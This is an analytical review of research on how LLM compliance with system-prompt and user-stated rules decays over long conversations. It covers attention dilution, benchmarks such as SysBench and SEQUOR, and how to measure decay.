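# Whether system-level or user-stated constraints decay faster in long conversations

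## How a conversation stores rules, and what it means for a rule to decay

Chatbots and software agents that run on large language models take standing instructions from operators and users. The operator, the company or developer behind the application, writes a system prompt, which comes before the conversation and tells the model how to behave throughout it. The user can add rules at any point, such as "answer in French from now on" or "never suggest a recipe with nuts". Models sometimes obey a rule of either kind at first and break it many turns later. An operator whose system prompt forbids legal advice needs to know whether the model will still follow that rule at turn forty, and a user with a nut allergy needs to know whether it will still follow one stated at turn three.

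Whether the operator's or the user's rules decay faster depends partly on how a model receives a conversation and partly on how one defines decay.

### What the model reads

A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, notes that models typically have a fixed maximum number of tokens per request. This maximum, called the context window, covers the system prompt, every earlier message, any documents or tool results, and the reply the model is writing.

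Inside the window, the conversation is a list of messages, each labeled with a role that shows where it came from: the system, the developer, the user, the assistant (the model itself) or a tool. The Model Spec reserves the system role for OpenAI's own messages and gives application makers a separate developer role, but the operator's text is commonly called the "system prompt" or "system message" in either case. The difference matters little for the comparison with users, because *Create a conversation*, a page of OpenAI's developer reference, ranks instructions in both roles above those in the user role. Such a ranking is called an instruction hierarchy. Model developers train models to follow it, and the effects show mainly when an operator and a user want different things.

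The model gets its rules from the conversation transcript and keeps no separate list of them. Each request is "independent and stateless", according to OpenAI's developer documentation, so the application has to resend the earlier messages with each new one. Some services will store the conversation for the developer, but they still feed it back in as input, and the limits of the context window still apply, according to an answer in the developer forum thread *Responses API*. When a model writes its thirty-first reply, it therefore normally works from a transcript that opens with the system prompt and still contains, word for word, what the user asked for at turn three.

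The text around the rule does change. A 40-token rule makes up a tenth of a 400-token transcript and one three-hundredth of a 12,000-token transcript. Models weigh earlier tokens against each other through a mechanism called attention, and one proposed cause of decay is attention dilution, in which a fixed piece of text gets a smaller share of that weight as more text arrives. Google's *Manage application history*, a guide for developers, warns that very long histories "might dilute the focus" of the model, but the warning is about old text crowding out the user's newest question, not about old rules. The transcript also fills up with the model's own replies, which serve as examples for the next one. This effect, called in-context reinforcement, can either protect a rule or help to undo it. Thirty replies in French make a thirty-first in French more likely, but a few slips into English make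 it less likely.

### Source, distance and order

In a hypothetical 30-turn conversation, each turn is one user message plus its reply and is 400 tokens long. The operator's rule is in the system prompt, and the user states a different rule just after turn 10. When the model begins its next reply after turn 30, the system prompt is 30 × 400 = 12,000 tokens back and the user's rule is 20 × 400 = 8,000 tokens back.

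If the model now breaks the operator's rule and keeps the user's, we can't tell why from this layout. The two rules have different sources, they are at different distances from the reply, and the user's rule came later. Ten replies also came before the user's rule, and some of them probably show the behaviour the user then asked the model to stop. Those replies remain in the transcript as examples, whereas no replies came before the operator's rule.

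The gap between the two distances stays at 4,000 tokens as the conversation continues. After 60 turns, the operator's rule is 24,000 tokens back and the user's is 20,000, although the ratio between them has shrunk from 1.5 to 1.2. Comparing the operator's rule at turn 20 with the user's rule at turn 30 puts both 8,000 tokens back, but the comparison is still uneven because the transcript at turn 30 is 50% longer.

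A fair test must change one variable at a time. To test the effect of source, an experimenter can put the same sentence in the system message in one run and at the top of the first user message in another, so that its distance from the reply differs by only a few tokens. To test distance, the experimenter can keep the role fixed and vary the amount of text between the rule and the reply. To test order, the experimenter can give two rules the same role and swap their positions. Tests of distance should also separate the number of tokens from the number of exchanges, because 12,000 tokens may be thirty exchanges or a single pasted document, and only the exchanges add replies that act as examples.

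Position alone could produce a difference between the two rules, in either direction. Primacy, an advantage for text at the start of the input, would favour the operator's rule throughout, and a rule in the user's first message almost as much. Recency bias, the tendency to follow text nearest the end, would favour the user's rule, 8,000 tokens from the end, over the operator's, 12,000 tokens from the end, and a fresh request over both. If models instead use the middle of the input less well than either end, the operator's rule should hold up, while the user's rule should start strong as the newest text and weaken as later turns follow it. The user's rule is a third of the way into the transcript at turn 30 but only a sixth of the way in by turn 60, so if relative position is what counts, compliance with it should then recover a little. None of these effects depends on who wrote the rule,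 so an experiment that always puts the system prompt first and finds that its rules last longer may have measured only primacy.

### Decay, replacement and deletion

In the strict sense, a rule decays when the model follows it less as the conversation grows, even though the rule is still in force and still in the context. A user who sees a rule stop working cannot easily tell whether it has decayed, is no longer in force, or is no longer in the context.

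A later instruction can replace an earlier one. If a user asks for short answers at turn 5 and long ones at turn 20, a long answer at turn 21 is correct. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, an instruction no longer applies once a later message at the same level of authority contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant, for instance by changing the subject. If a new message could be either a follow-up or a change of subject, the model should assume, when plausible, that the earlier context still matters.

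OpenAI has revised the document since, but the rule about later instructions very probably stands. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to it in the updates of December 2025 and August 2026. A larger revision followed on October 29, 2026, with OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists "an updated chain of command" (OpenAI's name for its hierarchy) among the contents. That update seems to have been mild, since the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". The changes to it that he describes concern what the highest-ranking rules are for and the demotion of a principle about side effects.

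A later user message can cancel an earlier user rule, because the two have equal authority. It cannot cancel an operator's rule, which ranks higher, unless the operator has left that choice to the user. So if a user changes their mind halfway through a conversation, the model should drop the user's old rule but keep any operator rule the user is not allowed to change. An experimenter who counts dropping either rule as a failure will make user-stated rules look more fragile than they are.

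Harder cases arise when a request could be either a standing rule or a one-off task. A user who asked for French at turn 5 may ask at turn 20 for an email to a landlord in English. The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec suggests that turn 21 should be in French. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, reports that under the new text a model should not treat a request from one particular setting as a lasting preference unless the user says so, and that inferred preferences never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. The same principle limits what can count as a user-stated rule. "Keep it short" may apply to one answer only, so a long answer two turns later is not necessarily evidence of decay. Tests therefore need wording such as "in every reply from now on".

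A rule also stays in force when the model breaks it. In the 2025 text, assistant messages have no authority, and the model should not let its own earlier messages influence how it interprets higher-ranking principles. If a user has asked for French and doesn't object when the model replies in English at turn 12, the request still applies at turn 13, and another English reply is a second breach. This kind of failure counts as decay, and in-context reinforcement makes it likely.

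A user may also mistake deletion for decay. A deleted rule is no longer in the model's input, so the model cannot follow it. According to Google's guide, developers cannot send the whole history with every request because of the token limit, the cost and the loss of focus, so they need a strategy for choosing what to send. The 2025 Model Spec explains that when a conversation outgrows what the model can process, ChatGPT shortens the history, prioritizing the newest and most relevant information, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see. Agent software often replaces old messages with a summary, a step called compaction. OpenAI's developer changelog for October 30, 2026 records that compaction now runs in the background by default in its Agents API.

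Deletion can also affect the two rules unequally. Suppose an application always sends the system prompt plus the last 20 turns. In the layout above, the user's rule is in the oldest turn still sent after turn 30 and is dropped one turn later, while the operator's rule is sent with every request. An experimenter can check for deletion by reading a log of what the application sent. Without a log, the experimenter can use a recall probe, a question that asks the model to restate the rule. A correct answer shows that the rule, or at least its content, is still available to the model, so deletion does not explain a breach in the next reply. A wrong answer is weaker evidence, since the model may have failed to find a rule that was still in its context.

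### How to measure decay

The compliance rate is the share of replies at a given turn, across many conversations, that obey the rule. Starting compliance is the rate in the first replies after the rule appears. One can measure loss as the drop in percentage points (starting compliance minus later compliance) or as the share retained (later compliance divided by starting compliance).

The figures in this table are invented for illustration. They describe one instruction in two placements. Each rate is taken just after the instruction appears and again 30 turns later.

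| Placement | At the start | 30 turns later | Drop in points | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System message | 60% | 54% | 6 | 90% |
| User message | 95% | 76% | 19 | 80% |

The instruction decays faster in the user message by both measures, losing about three times as many points and keeping a smaller share of its initial compliance. Yet after 30 turns, the model still obeys it in 76% of replies when it is in the user message and in only 54% when it is in the system message. A developer who moved the instruction into the system prompt because it "decays less" there would get worse behaviour at every turn up to that point. Most of the system placement's failures are not decay, since 40% of replies already break the rule at the first turn.

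If the trends continued, the lines would eventually cross, but when depends on the shape of the decline. If each placement kept losing the same number of points every 30 turns, they would meet after about 81 turns. If each instead retained the same share of its score every 30 turns, 90% for one and 80% for the other, they would meet after about 117. Two measurements aren't enough to tell a straight line from a curve, which is a reason to measure compliance at many turns rather than only the first and last.

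The samples are also small. Each figure comes from 100 independent conversations, so the standard error of the 6-point drop for the system placement is about 7 points. That drop could easily be noise, though the 19-point drop is unlikely to be.

Models also follow some rules by chance. Suppose the rule is to stay under 150 words, and half of the model's replies would do so without it. Compliance with the system placement then fell from 10 points above that baseline to 4, so the rule kept 40% of its effect. With the user placement, compliance fell from 45 points above the baseline to 26, so the rule kept 58%. Measured this way, the system placement lost the larger share, the reverse of what the table shows. Only a control run without the rule can show which measure is right.

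## System prompts tested over many turns

Work on fading system prompts usually cites one early experiment, from *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had two copies of the same chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds of one message each, and tracked how well one copy kept to its prompt.

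### Two chatbots and a probe question

One copy plays the user and opens with a random line such as "What's your take on celebrity culture?" The other copy is the agent, whose system prompt might be "Always reply in French." After the conversation ends, the experimenters return to each round, replace the user's message with a fixed probe question ("What do you do in London as a tourist?") and have the agent answer again. A short program scores each answer from 0 to 1, in this case by estimating the probability that the text is French. The probe answers never enter the conversation, so they can't affect later rounds. Unlike a recall probe, this question tests whether the agent obeys the rule.

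The team wrote 100 system prompts of five kinds: multiple-choice answers, a character for the agent, an answer format, facts to remember, and a language. They paired the prompts at random and averaged the results of 200 conversations. Llama 2 Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, gradually stopped following its prompts within the eight rounds. The paper plots this decline but doesn't give a number for it. GPT-3.5 Turbo declined less, with a 10% drop. Li and colleagues don't specify whether that means ten percentage points or a tenth of the starting score.

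The agent also began to follow its partner's system prompt. It saw only the messages written under that prompt, so it must have picked up the behaviour from the conversation. Li and colleagues reran the test with the partner's system prompt left blank and concluded that the partner's instructions did not explain the drift. But the partner was still a language model. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) object in *Persistent Personas?* that such self-chats mix the effect of conversation length with the effect of two models influencing each other.

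### Attention decay and split-softmax

Li and colleagues suspected that the agent's attention to its system prompt was shrinking. For each token the model wrote, they added up the attention weights on the system prompt's tokens to get π, the share of attention on the prompt. In one attention head of the smaller Llama 2 7B, across 12 conversations, π stayed almost flat within each reply but fell sharply from one turn to the next.

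Dilution predicts a smoother decline than this. If a language model spread its attention evenly, π would fall steadily with every new token, including the model's own. Li and colleagues explain the steps with a simplified geometric model, in which the language model's own tokens stay within the narrow region of its internal space that the system prompt already occupies, while the user's tokens widen that region. If they are right, the number of exchanges matters as well as the number of tokens, and a long reply weakens a rule less than a long message from the user does.

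Their remedy, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, where k is a setting between 0 and 1. It rescales every attention weight as the model writes:

- system-prompt tokens: new weight = old weight × π^k / π
- all other tokens: new weight = old weight × (1 − π^k) / (1 − π)

If the system prompt gets 4% of the attention and k is 0.5, the prompt's share rises to 20%, because the square root of 0.04 is 0.2. The weight of each prompt token is multiplied by five and the weight of every other token by about 0.83, which keeps the total at 1. If k is 1, the weights stay the same.

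Split-softmax requires no retraining. Li and colleagues compared it with repeating the system prompt before user messages and with classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. All three methods improved stability but reduced general ability, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. For the same drop in MMLU score, split-softmax gave equal or better stability. It did better early in the conversation, while repetition did better late but also used up the context window. The comparison used only five system prompts, in twenty pairings. Operators who rent a model through an API usually can't change its attention weights, so repetition is the only one of the three methods available to them.

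Split-softmax works, which is some evidence that lost attention causes the drift. It isn't conclusive, because repeating the rule also works, and that puts the rule closer to the reply.

### SysBench: five turns, 500 system messages

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SysBench*, dropped the second chatbot and used prepared user messages. They selected 500 system messages from online logs, had annotators rewrite them, and gave each one five user turns. The rules are of six types:

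- action, such as refusing any question about religion
- content, such as ending every reply with "Glad to help"
- background, such as a fictional future setting
- role, such as being a spy named Alex
- format, such as a limit of 20 words per sentence
- style, such as a formal and academic tone

GPT-4o graded the replies of sixteen models against a checklist written for each user message, and it agreed with human graders more than 94% of the time.

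SysBench has three metrics. The constraint satisfaction rate is the average share of the relevant rules that a reply obeys. The instruction satisfaction rate is the share of replies that obey every relevant rule. The session stability rate is the share of a conversation's five turns that come before the first breach. If a model breaks a rule only at turn 3, its instruction satisfaction rate for that conversation is 80% but its session stability rate is 40%. GPT-4o scored 87.1%, 76.4% and 54.4% on the three metrics, and no model had a higher session stability rate.

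The table covers the 356 conversations in which later messages build on earlier ones. Each turn column gives the share with no breach up to and including that turn. The last two columns, calculated from the others, are for turn 2 and turn 5, and give the share of conversations with no earlier breach that also had none at that turn.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Passed turn 2 | Passed turn 5 |
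|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.8% | 68.5% | 53.1% | 43.3% | 33.7% | 81% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81.7% | 64.0% | 51.7% | 41.0% | 32.3% | 78% | 79% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.3% | 64.0% | 52.0% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 78% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.9% | 48.3% | 32.0% | 22.2% | 17.7% | 69% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78.7% | 58.1% | 41.9% | 27.8% | 16.3% | 74% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 77.5% | 56.5% | 38.2% | 23.9% | 12.1% | 73% | 51% |

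The scores in the turn columns can't rise, because a conversation that fails once counts as a failure at every later turn, so their steep drop doesn't necessarily show decay. A model that broke a rule in a random fifth of its replies at every turn would score 80%, 64%, 51%, 41% and 33%, which is almost identical to GPT-4 Turbo's row. GPT-4 Turbo may still have decayed, because the conversations that reach turn 5 with no earlier failure are probably the easier ones, and a constant pass rate could hide some weakening.

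Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V2 are more likely to show real decay, since their pass rates fall by 15 and 22 points. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo got the same user messages and passed turn 5 about as often as turn 2, so hard questions at turn 5 can't fully explain the drop. The models' own earlier mistakes probably contributed, because compliance in these conversations improved when Qin and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with correct ones.

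Qin and colleagues compare models by the slope of their scores across turns, which can mislead because a model that starts low has less room to fall. Qwen2 7B has the gentlest slope of all sixteen models in the conversations with independent messages, but it started at only 36.1% and reached zero by turn 5.

Style rules had the lowest compliance of the six types in eight of the sixteen models, and action rules had the lowest in four more. Role rules had the highest compliance in every model except GPT-4 Turbo, perhaps because a question like "What is your name?" is enough to check many of them. The gaps between types were larger in weaker models. Compliance ranged from 86.5% on style to 93.5% on role in GPT-4o, and from 43.3% to 81.0% in Qwen2 7B. These scores are averages over all five turns, so they show which rules models break most often but don't show how fast compliance with each type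 decays.

### Longer conversations and newer models

Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran a much longer test, with more than 100 rounds and seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system message assigned a fictional character such as HAL 9000. The user messages were a fixed list of either interview questions for the character or ordinary tasks that real people had given chatbots. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and added the same test questions at each point. They also ran every model without a character as a control.

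The characters faded until the replies resembled those of the control runs. By the end, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished the two. The longest transcripts were between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, well inside each model's context window, so the fading wasn't caused by deletion of earlier text. Larger models lost less of their character, though even the largest lost a significant amount. The characters also faded faster in task conversations than in interviews, even after the researchers controlled for the number of tokens, so length alone doesn't set the rate of decay. Interview questions keep drawing the model back to its character, unlike task requests such as asking for a recipe.

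Another of their tests suggests that some of the decline may have nothing to do with the system prompt. They added a new formatting rule to the latest user message, immediately before the reply. In task conversations, compliance with these new rules also fell as the conversation grew longer, although most of the changes were not statistically significant. If the effect is real, long conversations make models somewhat worse at following any instruction, and only any further decline is specific to instructions given earlier.

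Decay may also level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that models' divergence from their original goal stabilized in rewriting tasks and simulated customer conversations, and that reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced it. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) reports that, for Gemini Flash-Lite, most of the decline in adherence came in a single turn. Under prompts that pressured the model's constraints, the share of its runs with poor adherence jumped from 42% at turn 1 to 79% at turn 2, then rose to 87% by turn 5. GPT-5.4's share never exceeded 21%. Neither model showed such a jump under neutral prompts, and both could still restate the constraints almost perfectly after every turn. User pressure therefore triggered Flash-Lite's failures, rather than forgotten constraints or conversation length alone.

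There are still few turn-by-turn measurements of current models, and a high failure rate alone does not show decay. Yeo and Kim (2026), in *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict*, gave models a rule in the system message and a question about an image, then graded a single reply. When the user made no conflicting request, GPT-5.4 obeyed 83.5% of the rules and Claude Opus 4.7 obeyed 79.4%. Because each test had only one reply, these failures cannot be the result of decay over a long conversation.

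### A theorem about forgotten prompts

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, put the dilution argument on a mathematical footing in October 2026. The theorem imagines two different prompts, each followed by exactly the same text, and compares the model's internal state in the two cases after t tokens of that text. The difference between the states obeys

difference ≤ C × P × (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

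where P is the length of the longer prompt in tokens, L is the number of layers in the model, and C is a constant that depends on the model's weights. The logarithm grows much more slowly than t, so the right-hand side eventually shrinks towards zero. In plain terms, if the text so far is the same, it matters less and less which prompt came before it.

The result holds for models that use standard softmax attention over the whole context and normalise the input to each layer, as most current models do. It requires limits on how strongly one token can attend to another, which follow from the normalisation. It also requires that the signals entering the normalisation steps never come close to zero, which Xiang checked on sample texts but did not prove in general. The theorem doesn't cover models that attend only to a sliding window of recent text.

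At its centre is a simple statement about dilution. The share of attention that any fixed set of tokens receives is at most

(number of tokens in the set) × (a constant) / (number of tokens visible)

The constant reflects how unevenly the model can spread its attention. If attention is perfectly even, the constant is 1 and a rule's share of the attention equals its share of the transcript. Trained models spread attention far less evenly. In the early layers of Pythia-160m, a small research model, the constant is above ten million, so the theorem's bound doesn't limit a 40-token prompt's share of attention until the text reaches hundreds of millions of tokens. The theorem therefore gives the eventual direction of the change but not its rate in any conversation a person might have.

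Xiang measured the rates in trained models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters. Beyond the first few layers, the prompt's trace shrank as a power of t, with an exponent between 0.55 and 0.7, so each doubling of the text left between 62% and 68% of the trace. Xiang then raised the model's attention to the prompt to offset the dilution. In a late layer of Pythia-160m, the exponent fell from 0.65 to 0.25, while the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 16%. An equally strong boost to a different stretch of text lowered the exponent only to 0.53. This is better causal evidence than the decline in π that Li and colleagues observed, because it controls for the disruption that any boost causes.

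Xiang also found that raw attention weights were poor predictors of the fading in fully trained models. Some tokens absorb a lot of attention without passing on any information about the prompt, so a falling π is weak evidence about how much influence a system prompt has left. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a rival explanation to dilution from Patel and colleagues, who attribute the fading to interference because attention has no mechanism for focusing harder on the task as competing text accumulates.

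The condition that the text is the same matters in practice because, in a real conversation, the prompt shapes the text, and in-context reinforcement can then sustain the prompt's effect. When Xiang let models write freely, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the output more than 80% of the time after 512 tokens, but it could no longer detect a changed detail or a paraphrase in the prompt.

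### Eight turns in French

Xiang also gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a system prompt to answer only in French. The user wrote in English for eight turns, asking each time for the next chapter of a story. The share of French was 90% in the first turn and between 81% and 87% afterwards. In 25 of the 32 conversations, the model stayed in French throughout.

Extra attention to the system prompt seemed to help a little. Xiang tried boosts that grew with the length of the conversation, at two strengths, and constant boosts of the same average size. The number of conversations entirely in French rose from 25 to 27 and 29 with the growing boosts, and to 27 and 28 with the constant ones. The largest gain is about 12 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9, so Xiang calls the differences trends, not significant effects, and sees no clear advantage in a growing boost. With so few conversations,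 the original drop is also uncertain.

As side effects, the boosts shortened replies by about 10% and tended to make the first reply echo the instruction. In a separate test that forced the model to write one very long reply, the share of outputs whose second half discussed the instruction itself rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%.

### The missing user-message group

These experiments give good evidence that system prompts can become less effective over a conversation, at least in some models. They can't show that system prompts weaken faster than user-stated rules, because almost none of them tested the same rule in a user message.

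The exception is in an appendix to the paper by Li and colleagues. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with the instruction in the system message and with the same text at the start of the first user message. The paper plots the two results side by side but does not compare them in the text or give figures for the difference. The test also covered only one old model, in conversation with a copy of itself.

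Dilution can't explain why one kind of rule would fade faster than the other, because it applies equally to both. Xiang's limit holds for any fixed set of tokens and depends on the total amount of text the model can see, not on who wrote the rule or how far back it is. In the 30-turn conversation described earlier, an operator's rule and a user's rule of equal length make up the same share of the transcript, so dilution alone would make them fade at the same rate. *Rhea* (2025), which proposes a new way of structuring a conversation's context, describes dilution as a problem for user instructions, which the model's own wordy output overwhelms. Qin and colleagues relabelled system messages as user messages in open-weight models and found that the share of attention on them barely changed.

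If one kind of rule does fade faster, something else must therefore be the cause, such as the rule's position, training that teaches models to rank operators above users, or the kinds of rules that operators and users tend to write. Comparing SysBench's scores with those from a separate test of user-stated rules would not distinguish these causes. A SysBench reply must satisfy more than two rules on average to count as a success, so a model could look less stable there than in a test with one rule per conversation, even if it treated system and user messages alike.

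## User-stated rules tested over fifty turns

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) is a much longer test, with 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each and every rule stated in a user message. It can show how much user-stated rules decay, and whether a rule stated mid-conversation lasts as well as one stated at the start. It has no system-prompt condition, so it can't be used to compare how fast user-stated and system-level rules decay.

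### Rules taken from real chats

The rules come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chatbot conversations from 2023. A language model extracted users' constraints on language, style, format or number, such as "Don't use the word 'and'", "Switch language to Russian" and "Write 2 paragraphs". The researchers left out rules about content, which were harder to extract and less likely to suit every task. The results therefore don't cover requests like "never suggest a recipe with nuts".

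After removing duplicates and offensive text, the team applied three filters. For each filter, they paired a rule with 100 tasks and used three language models as judges.

- **Satisfiable:** every judge had to find that the rule made sense for at least 70% of the tasks. A limit of 100 words passes, but a demand for a Python function doesn't.
- **Not trivial:** small models did the tasks without seeing the rule, and every judge had to find that at least 70% of their answers broke it.
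- **Objective:** small models did the tasks with the rule, and all three judges had to agree on whether the answer obeyed it in at least 70% of cases.

This left 1,446 rules. The triviality filter serves much of the purpose of a control run, because it removes any rule that models obey by chance more than 30% of the time.

A language model wrote the user messages, inventing 50 questions for each of 200 fictional people that follow the person through a day's activities. No question depends on an earlier answer, so every model tested gets the same user messages. The rule comes immediately before a question, and wording such as "In every reply, abide by this rule" makes clear that it applies to later replies too.

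GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, judged the replies. In a trial on answers written to obey or break a rule, it caught 98.8% of breaches but recognised only 88.3% of compliant answers. A model that always obeyed would score about 88% with one rule. With three rules, which the judge checks separately, it would score about 69% if the judge's errors were independent (0.883³ ≈ 0.69). These errors lower scores throughout a conversation, so they shouldn't cause a decline while the number of rules stays the same, but they can when it rises.

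### How far compliance fell

Canaverde and colleagues gave the rules in five ways, which they call regimes:

- one rule at the start
- three rules at the start
- one rule at the start, which a new rule replaces every five or ten turns
- one rule at the start, with a second and a third added at intervals of five or ten turns
- a mixture, in which up to three rules arrive every one to five turns and either join or replace the earlier ones

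The two intervals make seven settings, each with 200 conversations. A reply succeeds only if it obeys every rule in force. The team tested ten open-weight models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which performed best overall. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate fell between turn 1 and turn 50.

| Regime | Rules in force, turn 1 | Rules in force, turn 50 | Average fall, 11 models | Fall, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
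|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 1 | 1 | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| Three at once | 3 | 3 | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Replaced every 10 turns | 1 | 1 | 22.7 | 11.5 |
| Added every 10 turns | 1 | 3 | 65.4 | 40.0 |
| Mixed | varies | varies | 27.2 | 9.0 |

The paper marks these falls with a percent sign, but they are percentage points. Each success rate is a count out of 200 conversations, so it is a multiple of half a point. Nearly all the falls listed for individual models are also multiples of half a point, and relative falls would not follow that pattern. For added rules, the paper's text gives an average of 63, apparently because it combines the five-turn and ten-turn versions.

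The abstract gives smaller figures of more than 11% for one rule, more than 40% for multiple rules and more than 9% for rules added or replaced at random. These roughly match Gemini's results rather than the average, and the 40% applies to rules added one by one. They aren't minimums for all the models, since GLM-4.7-Flash lost only 4.5 points with one rule. In the mixed regime, though, Gemini stayed above 70% throughout and GLM-4.7-Flash didn't.

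Not all of the 65-point fall for added rules is decay. Three rules are harder to satisfy than one, and the judge's errors could account for up to 19 points (88 minus 69). Conversations that had three rules from the start are a better comparison, because the number of rules is equal once the third is added. Models still did worse when the rules were added over time. If distance were the cause, they would have done better, because two of the three rules were closer to the reply. The model's earlier replies are a more likely cause. When rules were added ten turns apart, the transcript already contained ten replies written without the second rule when it arrived, and twenty written without the third.

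### Decay or deletion?

When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, Canaverde and colleagues used a sliding window, which drops the oldest text. In the one-rule regime, the rule is in the oldest message, so it would be among the first text dropped. They acknowledge that some models exceeded their context windows "in certain cases" but give no count.

The average conversation lengths suggest that deletion was rare for most models. Gemma 3 4B had the largest fall with one rule, 54.5 points, but its conversations averaged only 27,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 12,000, and its context window holds about 128,000. Gemini's conversations averaged 34,000 tokens, and its window holds more than a million.

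The exception is GPT-oss-120B, which wrote much longer replies. Its one-rule conversations averaged 95,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 50,000. If the lengths were normally distributed, about a quarter of the conversations would exceed a 128,000-token window. Deletion of the rule could therefore explain a good part of the model's 35.5-point fall. But leaving this model out lowers the average fall only from 26.1 points to 25.2. GPT-oss-120B also lost 41 points in the mixed regime, where every active rule was at most 15 turns old and so still in the window.

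### Rules given mid-conversation

In the replacement regime, the user writes something like "Forget all constraints provided earlier" and then gives one new rule. With ten-turn intervals, this happens at turns 11, 21, 31 and 41, and average compliance returns to its first-turn level each time. Forty turns of history therefore didn't make models noticeably worse at following a rule they had just received, and harder questions later in the day can't explain the decline in the one-rule regime. This result differs from that of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, who had found hints that compliance with new rules slips as a conversation grows.

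Canaverde and colleagues observe, however, that compliance often declined more sharply after a rule was replaced than after the first turn. They don't quantify the difference, but their results allow a rough estimate. Compliance was back at its first-turn level at turn 41, then fell 22.7 points over the next nine turns. In the one-rule regime, it fell 26.1 points over forty-nine turns.

The pattern differs between models. Six of the eleven lost more with the nine-turn-old rule than with the forty-nine-turn-old one, including Qwen3 4B (23 points against 12.5), though for two of the six the gap was only one point, well within the noise. Llama 3.3 70B showed the reverse (18 against 30). The estimate also exaggerates the difference in speed if most of the decline under an opening rule happens in the first ten turns. The rules in each regime were chosen at random, so the comparison is between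 averages over different rules, not between the same rule placed at two different points.

If the pattern is real, a rule in the user's first message would hold up about as well as any opening rule, while one stated at turn 41 would fade sooner. An application's logs could then show users' rules failing faster than the operator's because users state theirs later, not because users have less authority.

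For a late rule to fade faster than the opening rule it replaces, the opening rule would need some advantage that the late rule lacks, such as primacy. Loss of recency can't explain the difference, because both rules start right next to the reply and lose that position one turn later.

Dilution alone doesn't explain these results either, since they were closer to the reverse of what it predicts. If a rule's share of the transcript determined compliance, a late rule would start weak and hardly change, while an opening rule would start strong and weaken quickly. Conversations in this regime averaged 30,000 tokens, or about 600 per turn. A 20-token rule given at turn 41 therefore starts at about 1/1,200 of the transcript and shrinks only to about 1/1,500 by turn 50. An opening rule starts as a large share of a very short transcript and shrinks to about 1/270 by turn 10.

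The two effects could work together. Being next to the reply might protect a new rule for a turn or two. After that, the late rule makes up a much smaller share of the text than the opening rule did at the same age. This would also explain why the one-rule and replacement regimes ended with similar average losses, because by turn 50 both rules are short passages in long transcripts and neither is new.

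In-context reinforcement is another possible explanation. By turn 41, the transcript contains forty replies written under four cancelled rules, and few of them are likely to satisfy the new rule. But these old examples outnumber the new ones most heavily at turn 41, when compliance is highest, so this explanation works only if the new rule's recency initially outweighs the old examples.

Several experiments could separate these causes:

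- To isolate the length of the history, an experimenter could state the same rule either at the start or after 24,000 tokens of pasted documents, with no earlier replies.
- To isolate habits, the experimenter could keep the conversation but rewrite the old replies so that they no longer follow the cancelled rules.
- A check of the failed replies would show whether they follow the old rule or no rule at all.

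*IHDec* (2026) tests rewritten replies, though in conflicts between system and user instructions. The researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with either a neutral filler or replies generated without the user's conflicting rule. Both changes reduced the decline in compliance with the system prompt. The filler also shortens the transcript, so the result with generated replies is better evidence that the content of earlier replies matters.

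### When a cancelled rule comes back

The judge in SEQUOR checks only the rules in force, so the scores don't show whether a model that breaks a new rule has gone back to the old one. Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, measure this separately. In their scripted conversations of four to eight turns, the user adds rules, amends them, revokes them, and sometimes changes the subject before returning to the task. Simple programs then score each reply in two ways:

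- **Persistence** is the share of the rules in force that the reply obeys.
- **Relapse** is the share of cancelled rules that the reply still follows.

The relapse score excludes any rule that ordinary replies satisfy by chance more than 10% of the time. A ban on a particular word, for example, is a poor test because about 94% of ordinary replies satisfied it anyway.

A model can relapse into a revoked rule without breaking a current one, and vice versa. If a user revokes a request for bullet points without replacing it, a bulleted reply is a relapse but breaks no current rule. If the user changes the required language from French to German and the model answers in English, it breaks the new rule without relapsing.

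In the small model Llama 3.1 8B, persistence fell at every turn, from 88.7% at the first to 65.3% at the eighth, while relapse stayed between 9% and 13% with no trend. If old habits caused most of the decline, relapse should probably have risen as persistence fell, so most of these failures look like ordinary decay. Two changes during the conversation make this evidence less clear. The number of rules in force can rise from one to three, which makes later replies harder. The number of cancelled rules also grows, so a constant relapse rate means more relapses per reply.

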